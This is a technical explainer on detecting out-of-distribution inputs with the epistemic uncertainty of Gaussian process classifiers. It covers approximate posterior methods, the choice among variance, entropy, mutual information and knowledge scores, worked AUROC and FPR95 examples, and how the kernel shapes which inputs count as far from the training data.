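# Out-of-distribution detection with the epistemic uncertainty of Gaussian process classifiers

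## Out-of-distribution inputs, Gaussian processes and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. It learns to do this from training data, which are examples that already have labels. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike those examples, so that a person or another program can treat the resulting labels with suspicion. Some detectors use Gaussian processes, a statistical method that produces a range of plausible functions where most methods produce one. When these functions differ widely for an input, the training data don't settle the answer, and the detector treats this as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

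Classifiers need out-of-distribution detection because they assign one of their known labels to every input, even one unlike their training data. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes a classifier as a function from the set of all possible inputs to the labels 1 to K. Training covers only part of that set, and none of the labels means "something else". *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* gives the example of somebody uploading a limb radiograph to a chest X-ray classifier by mistake. The classifier still returns probabilities for chest diseases.

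Most neural classifiers compute a probability for each class, and the largest serves as the classifier's confidence. This confidence is not reliably low on inputs from classes absent from the training data. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) measured it on three collections of plankton images. The classifiers correctly labelled 96 to 98 per cent of images from known classes, but their confidence still exceeded 0.90 on 28.0, 50.4 and 38.5 per cent of images from unknown categories in the three collections. They assigned images from each unknown category mostly to one or a few known classes, which would inflate the counts of those classes in an ecological survey.

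These classifiers already used features (the numerical description of an image inside a neural network) from DINOv2, a strong pretrained vision network. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) also finds that DINOv2 features improve accuracy on known classes without removing confident errors on unknown inputs that resemble a known class. Confident errors do more harm than low-confidence ones because a screening pipeline that refers only low-confidence cases to a person misses them. Their frequency varies by field. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes them as rare but particularly dangerous in classifiers that identify tumours from DNA methylation.

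### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the probability distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other distribution. There are infinitely many of these, so experimenters pick one by choosing a test set. For a classifier of animal photographs, the OOD test set might contain pictures of house numbers, or of an animal missing from the training classes.

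No agreed mathematical definition goes further than this, as D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Their working definition is that an input is OOD if it is improbable under p(x), the distribution of the training inputs, or lies where p(x) is zero. They do not claim that this captures what people mean by the term. They complain that without some definition nobody can prove that a detector works, and that each detection method in effect uses its own definition.

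Published definitions of OOD conflict. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts test data as OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the term to any single input outside the ID part of the input space. *COOkeD* (2025) restricts it to new classes, so a familiar object in strange lighting remains ID because the classifier should be able to label it. If a classifier learned cats from clear photographs and a detector flags a photograph of a cat in thick fog, the flag is correct under the broadest of these definitions but a false alarm under the narrowest.

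The disagreement is largely about two kinds of change. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were not in the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that encounters a bicycle but has no such category. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the classes the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. If X is the input and Y is its label, P(X) changes under covariate shift but P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, does not.

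Semantic shift and covariate shift call for different responses. Under semantic shift, every label on the list is wrong, and the model should make no prediction, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Under covariate shift, the right label is still available and the classifier may well find it, so refusing to predict can throw away a correct answer.

The line between covariate shift and semantic shift depends partly on a dataset's labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that beach and snow are labels in ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, whereas other datasets would treat them as background. If a classifier is trained on photos of dogs on grass, a photo of a dog on snow is a covariate shift when snow counts as background, but arguably a semantic shift when snow is a label.

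### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, defined by the requirement that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. It describes our uncertainty about the values of an unknown function f at all possible inputs before we see data. The standard account is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), whose chapter *Regression* covers predicting a real number rather than a class.

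Two ingredients fix this starting distribution, the prior. One is the mean function, which most users set to zero. The other is the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values of f at inputs x and x′, in other words how strongly the one bears on the other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here |x − x′| is the distance between the inputs, σ_f² is the prior variance of f at any single input, and ℓ is the length-scale, roughly how far the input must move before f can change much. The values of f at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, and the correlation decreases with distance. Other kernels define nearness differently.

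Suppose now that there are n training inputs with observed values y₁ to yₙ, each equal to f at that input plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_n². Conditioning the prior on these observations gives the posterior. At a new input x\* the posterior for f(x\*) is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\bar f_* = k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y$$

$$V[f_*] = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

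The symbols are as follows:

- y is the column of the n observed values;
- K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between every pair of training inputs;
- k\* is the column of n kernel values between x\* and each training input, and the sign ⊤ turns it into a row;
- I is the identity matrix, so that σ_n²I adds the noise variance along the diagonal of K;
- the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse.

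The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance is the prior variance, k(x\*, x\*), minus a term that reflects how much information the observations provide about f at x\*.

For example, suppose there is one training input, with observed value 1, and let σ_f² = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ_n² = 0.01. Every matrix is then a single number. At distance 1 from the training input, the kernel value is exp(−½) = 0.607, so the mean is 0.607 / 1.01 = 0.601 and the variance is 1 − 0.607² / 1.01 = 0.636.

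| Distance from the training input | Kernel value | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.601 | 0.636 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.000 |

Almost no uncertainty remains at the training input. Three length-scales away, the observation has practically no effect, and the variance is back to its prior value.

The observed values y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the observation had been −1, all three means in the table would change sign and the variances would stay the same. So for fixed kernel settings, the regression variance depends on where the training inputs lie, not on their labels. This makes the method attractive for OOD detection, because the variance tracks how well the data cover a region. It also means that two neighbouring training inputs with contradictory labels reduce the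 variance exactly as much as two with matching labels.

The qualification about fixed settings matters because users commonly choose ℓ, σ_f and σ_n by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed values. The labels therefore affect the predictive variance through these settings. In one demonstration, Rasmussen and Williams generated data with ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation σ_n of 0.1, then fixed ℓ at a wrong value and fitted the other settings. With ℓ = 0.3, the fitted σ_n dropped to 0.00005 and the error bars widened rapidly away from the data. With ℓ = 3, the fitted σ_n rose to 0.89, and the result was a slowly varying function with a lot of noise.

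Gaussian process classifiers squash a real-valued latent function into probabilities because class labels are not real numbers with Gaussian noise. For the same reason, they usually have to approximate the posterior.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The formulas separate two kinds of uncertainty. V[f\*] is uncertainty about the function, which decreases with more data. In the example above, one observation leaves a variance of about 0.01 at the training input, and a hundred observations at the same input would leave about 0.0001. The noise variance of 0.01 is the uncertainty about the next observation that remains even when the function is known, and more observations do not reduce it.

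Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function or classifier is right. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains because the label itself is ambiguous or noisy. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the split is a modelling convention and not a fact about the data, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features. For example, ripeness is hard to judge from a black-and-white photograph of a tomato, and colour would help but more black-and-white photographs would not.

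*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with an olive. Only about 60 per cent of people say yes when asked whether an olive is a fruit. They know what olives are, but the category "fruit" is fuzzy. Someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told that it is a "blicket" might also be 60 per cent sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket. In this case they are unsure because they have seen too few examples, and the word might apply only to things in cocktails. A few more examples would resolve their uncertainty about blickets, but not people's uncertainty about whether an olive is a fruit.

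A classifier that outputs a single probability returns 0.6 in both cases, while a distribution over classifiers preserves the difference between them. Wang and colleagues show this with two neighbouring training points that have opposite labels. Close to the pair, the plausible classifiers all give a probability near 0.5. Far from it, some give nearly 0 and others nearly 1. The average is 0.5 in both places, but the spread is larger far from the pair.

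They then test a Gaussian process classifier, fitted to the features of a pretrained network, on the olive questions. They report "episteme", a measure of the classifier's certainty about the probability (higher means more certain), and "alea", the average uncertainty about the label, which cannot exceed about 0.69 for a yes-or-no question.

| Question | Probability of yes | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
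| Is an olive a fruit? | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Is an olive on a tree a blicket? | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The fruit row fits the story well, with a probability close to the human figure, ample knowledge and a label about as fuzzy as it can be. The blicket row fits less well. Its episteme is low, as it should be after so little evidence, but its probability is 91 per cent instead of 60, and Wang and colleagues themselves call it irrational to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 when episteme is low. The table therefore shows a high probability based on very little evidence instead of equal probabilities with different causes, and this is a greater practical concern.

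Epistemic uncertainty is the natural candidate for OOD detection. A blurred photograph of a familiar animal can leave every plausible classifier equally undecided. D'Angelo and Henning argue that a detector based on total uncertainty would wrongly flag such an ambiguous input as OOD. A detector based on epistemic uncertainty would avoid this error, because it responds only to differences between the classifiers.

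### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a detector

A detector computes a detection score for each input, such as the posterior variance, and compares it with a threshold. It flags inputs that score above the threshold as OOD and accepts the rest as ID. Throughout this report, a higher score means that an input is more likely OOD. Higher confidence means the opposite, so the detection score is the negative of the confidence when a detector uses confidence.

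Gillis and Trappenberg list the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, among the usual measures of success. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Another common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of ID inputs, so lower is better.

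Five inputs of each kind are enough to work both out by hand. The scores below are invented.

| ID score | OOD score | ID scores below this OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 5 |

Pairing each of the 5 OOD inputs with each of the 5 ID inputs gives 25 pairs. The OOD input has the higher score in 22 of them (the sum of the last column), so the AUROC is 22 / 25 = 0.88.

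FPR95 requires the detector to accept at least 95 per cent of the ID inputs. Four of the five is only 80 per cent, so it has to accept all five, which sets the threshold at 0.60. Two of the five OOD inputs, with scores of 0.25 and 0.50, fall below the threshold, so FPR95 is 2 / 5, or 40 per cent.

The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If the ID input at 0.60 had scored 0.95 instead, the AUROC would fall to 19 / 25 = 0.76, which still looks respectable. FPR95 would jump to 100 per cent, because the threshold would have to rise to 0.95 and every OOD input would be accepted as ID. Having only five ID inputs exaggerates the effect. With 10,000 ID images, the 500 highest scores may lie above the threshold, so one odd image makes almost no difference. But if slightly more than one ID image in twenty scores as high as the OOD images, FPR95 will be poor however well the detector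 ranks the others.

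## From the Gaussian process posterior to a detection score

Gaussian process regression has a formula for the exact posterior variance, but classification does not, so a detector's output depends on how its designer approximates the posterior and on which score they compute from it.

### Why class labels make the posterior non-Gaussian

Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A Gaussian process classifier turns the latent value f at an input into a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A common choice is the probit link Φ(f), the probability that a standard normal variable is below f. Another is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ). With the probit link, a label y has probability Φ(yf), and Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the latent values f₁ to fₙ at the training inputs:

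$$p(f \mid \text{data}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,N(f \mid 0, K)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Phi(y_i f_i)$$

N(f | 0, K) is the Gaussian process prior and Z is the marginal likelihood.

In regression, each observation contributes a Gaussian factor centred on the observed value, and a product of Gaussians is again Gaussian. With Φ, however, a label of +1 makes strongly negative values of f implausible but fits f = 3 and f = 30 almost equally well. *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) illustrates this with one training input, a prior variance of 25 and the label +1. The resulting posterior is skewed, with a peak fairly close to zero and most of its probability further to the right, in a long tail.

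Random sampling can get as close to the exact posterior as patience allows, but it is slow. In the comparison by Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, it took over 500 times as long as the fastest approximation. Most methods therefore substitute a Gaussian for the posterior. For all the Gaussian approximations they compare, the variance at a new input x\* has the same form:

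$$V[f_*] \approx k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K+W^{-1})^{-1}k_*$$

W is a diagonal matrix with one positive number wᵢ for each training input. The formula is the same as for regression, but with W⁻¹ in place of σ_n²I, so each label acts like a real-valued observation with noise variance 1/wᵢ. The approximation used to compute W affects the variance near the data, but far from the data the variance returns to its prior value, as in regression with the squared exponential kernel.

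### Laplace's method and expectation propagation

Laplace's method uses Newton's method to find the peak of the posterior, then centres a Gaussian there with a width set by the curvature at the peak.

Expectation propagation (EP) replaces each factor Φ(yᵢfᵢ) with a Gaussian-shaped factor and then improves these one at a time:

1. Remove the Gaussian factor for input i from the current approximation.
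2. Multiply what remains by the exact factor Φ(yᵢfᵢ), and compute the mean and variance of fᵢ under the result.
3. Choose a new Gaussian factor for input i that gives the same mean and variance.
4. Go on to the next input, and repeat the whole cycle until the factors stop changing.

When Kuss and Rasmussen wrote, nobody had proved that this always converges, but they had never seen it fail to converge with the probit link.

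Their example with one training input is small enough to calculate. The last column is the probability of a second +1 label at the same input.

| Posterior | Mean | Variance | Probability that f is below 0 | Probability of another +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.91 | 9.70 | 6% | 0.91 |
| EP | 3.91 | 9.70 | 10% | 0.88 |
| Laplace | 1.85 | 5.47 | 21% | 0.77 |

With a single input, EP reproduces the mean and variance exactly and gets only the shape wrong. Laplace's method gives little more than half the true variance and less than half the true mean. The error in the mean affects prediction more, so the classifier is underconfident about the class even though its latent variance is too small.

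More data can make Laplace's method less accurate, because each training point adds a dimension to the posterior. In high dimensions most of a Gaussian's probability lies in a thin shell away from its centre, so the peak of the posterior can be far from its mean. Nickisch and Rasmussen compared the methods on 767 training images of handwritten 3s and 5s, with kernel settings that maximised EP's estimate of the marginal likelihood. EP agreed almost perfectly with long sampling runs, while Laplace's method underestimated the variances somewhat and the means severely. With a much smaller prior variance, the posterior was nearly Gaussian and Laplace's method worked well.

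Labels also affect the variance directly, unlike in regression with fixed settings. With the logistic function, Laplace's method sets wᵢ = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of class +1 at the peak. A training input with p = 0.5 acts like an observation with noise variance 4, and one with p = 0.99 like an observation with noise variance 101. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and there are 100 labels at the same input. The method gives a variance of 0.04 there if 50 labels are +1 and 50 are −1, and 0.24 if all 100 are +1. The variance is larger in the second case because 100 identical labels are compatible with any sufficiently large f, while an even split restricts f to values near zero.

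So among well-covered inputs, those that are easy to classify can have a higher latent variance than those on the boundary between the classes. Both values in the example are far below the prior variance of 1, but if a detector uses the variance as its score, an input at a moderate distance from ambiguous training data could score lower than a familiar, easy one.

### Variational inference and inducing points

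Variational inference chooses the Gaussian Q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to the true posterior P:

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P) = \int Q(f)\,\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}\,df$$

The integrand becomes very large where Q puts probability and P puts almost none. The best Q therefore avoids such places, so it misses part of P's long tail and is too narrow. Nickisch and Rasmussen found that Q slightly underestimated the variance and slightly overestimated the mean, which made the predictions overconfident. An older variant, which puts a separate lower bound on each label's factor, severely underestimated the variance.

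All these methods need matrix operations whose cost grows with the cube of the number of training inputs. This is impractical for millions of examples. Sparse methods summarise the posterior through its values at a much smaller set of m locations, the inducing points. If S is the covariance of the approximate posterior at those points, the variance at a new input is

$$V[f_*] \approx k(x_*,x_*) - k_m^{\top}K_m^{-1}(K_m - S)K_m^{-1}k_m$$

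Here K_m holds the kernel values between the inducing points and k_m those between the inducing points and x\*. The training inputs no longer appear in the formula and affect the variance only through S, the kernel settings and the placement of the inducing points. If a small group of training images has no inducing point nearby, the variance there stays near its prior value and a detector will treat those images as unfamiliar. This error makes the variance too large, while the narrowness of variational posteriors makes it too small, and which effect is larger at a given input depends largely on where the inducing points are.

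### The Dirichlet transform

Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, get rid of the iterative fitting by turning the labels into real-valued targets. The exact formulas for regression then apply. With C classes, the transform works as follows:

1. Describe the unknown class probabilities at each training input by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. It has one parameter α for each class. Set α to 1 + α_ε for the observed class and to α_ε for every other class, where α_ε is a small number such as 0.01.
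2. Write the Dirichlet distribution in terms of C independent gamma variables. Dividing each of them by their sum gives the class probabilities.
3. Replace each gamma variable with a lognormal variable of the same mean and variance. The logarithm of a lognormal variable is Gaussian, and here it has the following variance and mean:

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \tilde y = \ln\alpha - \frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{2}$$

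4. Fit a separate Gaussian process regression for each class, with ỹ as the target and σ̃² as the noise variance.

To predict, the classifier draws latent values from the C posteriors, exponentiates them and divides by their sum. (The Gaussian process probes of Wang and colleagues use a two-class version with a Beta distribution.)

The noise now varies from one training input to the next, but for each class it takes only two values.

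| α_ε | Target, observed class | Noise variance, observed class | Target, other classes | Noise variance, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.65 | −3.50 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | −0.33 | 0.69 | −6.91 | 4.62 |
| 0.001 | −0.35 | 0.69 | −10.36 | 6.91 |

An image of a cat is thus a much more precise observation for the "cat" process than for the "dog" process. With a prior variance of 1, α_ε = 0.01 and a single training image, the posterior variance at that image falls to 0.41 for its own class but only to 0.82 for every other class. Each input therefore has C variances, one per class, which a detector has to reduce to a single score, for example by averaging them or by using only the predicted class's variance.

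The variances also depend on α_ε. In the same example, the variance for the other classes is 0.71 with α_ε = 0.1 and 0.87 with α_ε = 0.001. Milios and colleagues warn against choosing α_ε by the marginal likelihood, which tends to be higher for large values because they bring the targets closer together and make them easier to fit. They instead choose the value that gives the training labels the highest average log probability. This value was 0.1 for one of their datasets, 0.01 for five and 0.001 for three. Because the criterion is based on label prediction, it is not guaranteed to give the best variance for detection.

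The transform was tested on nine public datasets, with between about 11,000 and 4 million training examples, against sparse variational classification with 200 to 500 inducing points. Its accuracy tended to lie between those of variational classification and plain regression on the labels. Its calibration, the agreement between confidence and actual accuracy, was good without later correction. It was also faster by orders of magnitude. On three datasets, using some of the time saved for more inducing points brought its error below that of the variational classifier.

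On two-class data, the transform appeared to give a narrower distribution over classifiers than the variational method, although both were well calibrated. Milios and colleagues left this difference to future work. It matters for OOD detection because an epistemic score measures the width of that distribution. Their test sets were random splits of the same data, so the good calibration is evidence only about in-distribution inputs.

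### Candidate scores

Suppose an approximation has supplied a latent mean μ and variance σ² at a new input, and that there are two classes and a probit link. Averaging Φ(f) over the Gaussian gives the probability of class +1:

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Four scores are then natural candidates, each higher for inputs that look less familiar:

- the posterior variance, σ²;
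- one minus the top class probability, 1 − max(p, 1 − p);
- the predictive entropy, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 bits when the label is certain and 1 bit when p = 0.5;
- the mutual information, h(p) − E[h(Φ(f))], where E denotes the average over the posterior of f.

The term E[h(Φ(f))] is the average entropy of the individual plausible classifiers and measures aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the total leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the classifiers.

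Mutual information became a score for Gaussian process classifiers through active learning, in which a program chooses the inputs that a person should label next. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to choose the input whose label would reduce uncertainty about f the most. The obvious calculation needs the entropy of a distribution over functions, with a fresh posterior for every candidate input and every possible label. But the information that the label carries about f equals the information that f carries about the label, and the latter requires only the entropies of a two-valued label. They obtained a closed formula for the probit link:

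$$I \approx h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}}\approx 1.043$$

(C is now a constant and not the number of classes.) The table applies the formula to four inputs.

| Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability of +1 | One minus top probability | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
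|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1.41 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Both inputs with mean 0 have an entropy of 1 bit, but their mutual information differs by a factor of about 12 because the plausible classifiers disagree substantially about the class only at the larger variance.

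Posterior variance and mutual information measure epistemic uncertainty, while predictive entropy and one minus the top probability mix it with aleatoric uncertainty. With two classes, predictive entropy and one minus the top probability rank inputs identically, because both increase as the predicted probability of either class approaches 0.5. They therefore have the same AUROC and FPR95. With three or more classes, their rankings can differ.

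The two epistemic scores also differ from each other. At a variance of 4, mutual information falls from 0.54 to 0.25 bits when the mean rises from 0 to 3, because more of the plausible classifiers predict the same class. This usefully lowers the score of the familiar, easy inputs with raised variance described above, but it also means that mutual information can miss an unfamiliar input if nearly all the plausible classifiers assign it the same label.

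With the squared exponential kernel, μ returns to 0 far from the data, so the total uncertainty, measured by entropy, reaches its maximum of 1 bit there. But an ambiguous input near the data can score just as high. Mutual information separates distant inputs from ambiguous nearby ones only if the prior variance is large enough. Far from the data, it is 0.28 bits for a prior variance of 1, 0.54 for 4 and 0.80 for 25.

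Houlsby and colleagues found the same weakness of entropy in active learning. One of their artificial datasets has a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes, and choosing inputs by entropy worked poorly on it. On many real datasets entropy did as well as mutual information, which they took as a sign that those labels contain little noise. They measured how quickly a classifier improved with new labels, so their results don't show whether epistemic scores are also better at finding OOD inputs.

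Errors in the approximate posterior carry over into the score. On a cancer dataset, Houlsby and colleagues compared the input that each approximation would select with the best input according to extensive sampling. The input chosen with EP had 7.5 per cent less mutual information than the best one, and the input chosen with Laplace's method had 42 per cent less. Their closed formula by itself reduced the mutual information by only 0.16 per cent, so nearly all the loss came from approximating the posterior.

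Checking the predicted probabilities may not reveal such errors because, as Nickisch and Rasmussen point out, p depends only on μ/√(1 + σ²). The two inputs in the table with a probability of 0.91, for example, have variances of 0.1 and 4. If an approximation gave one of them the other's mean and variance, its accuracy and calibration would not change, but the mutual information for that input would be wrong by a factor of about 12.

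### Mean and variance as novelty scores

An early test of such scores was *One-Class Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2010), in which Kemmler, Rodner and Denzler trained on images from a single category and labelled them all 1. The prior mean was zero, so the posterior mean falls towards 0 away from the training images. The variance rises there, as in the earlier regression example. Either the variance or the negated mean can therefore serve as a novelty score. They also tried the predicted probability of the label 1 and the mean divided by the standard deviation.

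The experiments used the 101 object categories of the Caltech 101 image dataset. For each category, the model was trained on 15 random images and tested on the remaining ones, with Caltech's background images as the novel inputs. This was repeated 50 times with new random splits. One kernel compared images by colour features and another by the directions of edges in greyscale versions. The comparison method was Support Vector Data Description (SVDD), which fits the smallest sphere around the training data and can leave some outliers outside. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all categories.

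| Score | Colour features | Edge features |
|---|---|---|
| Regression variance | 0.766 | 0.692 |
| Regression probability | 0.761 | 0.696 |
| Regression mean / standard deviation | 0.755 | 0.696 |
| Regression mean | 0.736 | 0.693 |
| Variance from Laplace's method | 0.758 | 0.686 |
| Variance from EP | 0.757 | 0.685 |
| SVDD, best setting | 0.746 | 0.690 |

With colour features, the regression variance was significantly better than every other score, but it beat SVDD by only 0.02. With edge features, that lead almost vanished. Changing the features made a bigger difference, about 0.07 for the variance. Laplace's method and EP did not improve on regression, even though their noise models suit class labels better. This is not very surprising, since all the labels were the same and the useful information was in the images' positions in feature space.

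The averages hide large differences between categories. For leopards, the AUROC of the mean dropped substantially with more than 8 training images. Kemmler and colleagues suspected that their kernel was too inflexible and added a parameter that controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With 100 training images and a suitable parameter value, the mean reached an AUROC above 0.9 on leopards and beat the variance. For faces, raising the same parameter soon made the mean perform worse. They had no efficient way to choose the parameter's value from the training images alone.

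Kemmler and colleagues also relate the variance to the Mahalanobis distance, an older measure of novelty. This is a point's distance from the mean of the data, relative to the data's spread in each direction. For a suitably centred kernel, the variance is proportional to the square of this distance in the kernel's feature space, so two kernels can give the same image very different scores.

### The knowledge score

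A variance of 0.6 is hard to interpret without the prior variance. If that was 0.6 too, the data have contributed nothing, and if it was 60, they have removed 99 per cent of the uncertainty. Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, therefore measure the share of the prior variance that the data have removed:

$$G(x_*) = \frac{k(x_*,x_*) - V[f_*]}{k(x_*,x_*)} = \frac{k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_*}{k(x_*,x_*)}$$

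In Gaussian process regression, G is always between 0 and 1. In the earlier regression example, it is 0.99 at the training input, 0.36 one length-scale away and nearly 0 three length-scales away. High values mean an input is familiar, so the corresponding detection score is 1 − G.

With the squared exponential kernel, or any other kernel with the same prior variance everywhere, 1 − G is the posterior variance divided by a constant. It therefore ranks inputs exactly as the variance does and has the same AUROC. Unlike the variance, it does not change with the units of the output, which makes a threshold easier to interpret. If the prior variance differs between inputs, the two scores can rank them differently.

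Butler and colleagues use G to decide when a model should withhold judgement. In a test on artificial data, they trained a regression on 50 points with x between 0 and 1, then used it to find anomalous outputs among 1,000 test points, some beyond x = 1. An output was anomalous if it lay too far from the prediction at its x. When they first set aside the points with low G as "unknown", the detector did considerably better on the rest. This is encouraging, but some improvement was to be expected because the filter leaves out the region where the model has no data.

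They also applied the score to real measurements. When a model of average electricity use in 370 Portuguese households predicted several days beyond its training data, G declined as the forecast moved further ahead. In a recording of a fetus's heart rate, G fell slightly across short gaps and much more across long ones, which could help decide which gaps are safe to fill in. The heart-rate example uses only one randomly selected recording, and both applications assume that the kernel describes the signal correctly, because G does not depend on whether the predictions are right.

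All these experiments concern regression, but G also stays between 0 and 1 for the Gaussian approximations used in classification, since the term they subtract from the prior variance is never negative. For the single +1 label with a prior variance of 25, G is 0.61 with EP and 0.78 with Laplace's method. Laplace's value is higher only because the method underestimates the variance, so a detector with a fixed threshold on G would accept more inputs with Laplace's method than with EP. Butler and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work.

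## How the kernel decides which inputs count as far away

Every score described so far depends on the positions of the training inputs only through kernel values. An input counts as far from the training data if it has little correlation with the training inputs under the kernel, which may not match how far away it is in ordinary distance.

### One training point, two kernels

Suppose the only training point is at x = 10 and the observation noise has variance 1. Take first the squared exponential kernel, which most of this literature calls the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, with a prior variance and length-scale of 1. At a distance d from the training point, the posterior variance is 1 − exp(−d²)/2. The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xx′, gives instead

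$$V[f(x)] = x^2 - \frac{(10x)^2}{100+1} = \frac{x^2}{101}$$

| Input x | Distance from the training point | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, linear kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.00 | 3.96 |
| 100 | 90 | 1.00 | 99.01 |

With the linear kernel, the variance is zero at the origin, where there is no data, and 0.99 at the training point. This is because the kernel defines a prior over straight lines through the origin. These lines all have the value 0 at x = 0, so the function's value there is certain even before any data arrive. The observation reduces the variance of the slope from 1 to 1/101, which shrinks the function's variance by the same factor everywhere. The knowledge score G is therefore 100/101 at every input except the origin, where it is undefined,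 so it cannot rank inputs.

With the RBF kernel, the variance is practically flat beyond three length-scales, as in the earlier regression example. Inputs at 0, 20 and 100 all score 1.00. Their exact variances differ slightly, but 64-bit arithmetic rounds the variance to exactly 1 beyond about six length-scales. So the RBF kernel separates near inputs from far ones but cannot rank the far ones. This does not harm a detector as long as the ID inputs stay out of the flat region. Any ID inputs in that region get the same score as the OOD inputs, so no threshold can separate them.

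Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, claim that Gaussian process methods always give high uncertainty on OOD data, but their theorem covers only two-class classification with Laplace's method. They prove that, in this setting, the predicted probability approaches 0.5 as the kernel values between a new input and all the training inputs approach zero. They acknowledge that a kernel that overestimates similarity will miss OOD inputs. The linear kernel does this, because its value between x and the training point is 10x, which grows without limit as x moves away.

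The theorem does apply to the linear kernel at the origin. The kernel value there is 0, so the classifier returns a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit, but the latent variance is also 0. A detector that uses entropy would therefore flag this input, while one that uses latent variance would treat it as perfectly known.

### Why the RBF variance follows the data

D'Angelo and Henning explain the good behaviour of the RBF kernel by writing the regression variance as

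$$V[f_*] = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

where the weights βᵢ depend on the new input and on all the training inputs. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates the density p(x) of the data by placing a small bump on each training point and adding up the bumps. Loosely, then, the variance is a constant minus p(x). The comparison needs a prior variance that is the same everywhere and a kernel that falls steadily with distance. It becomes exact only with infinite data and a length-scale that shrinks to zero.

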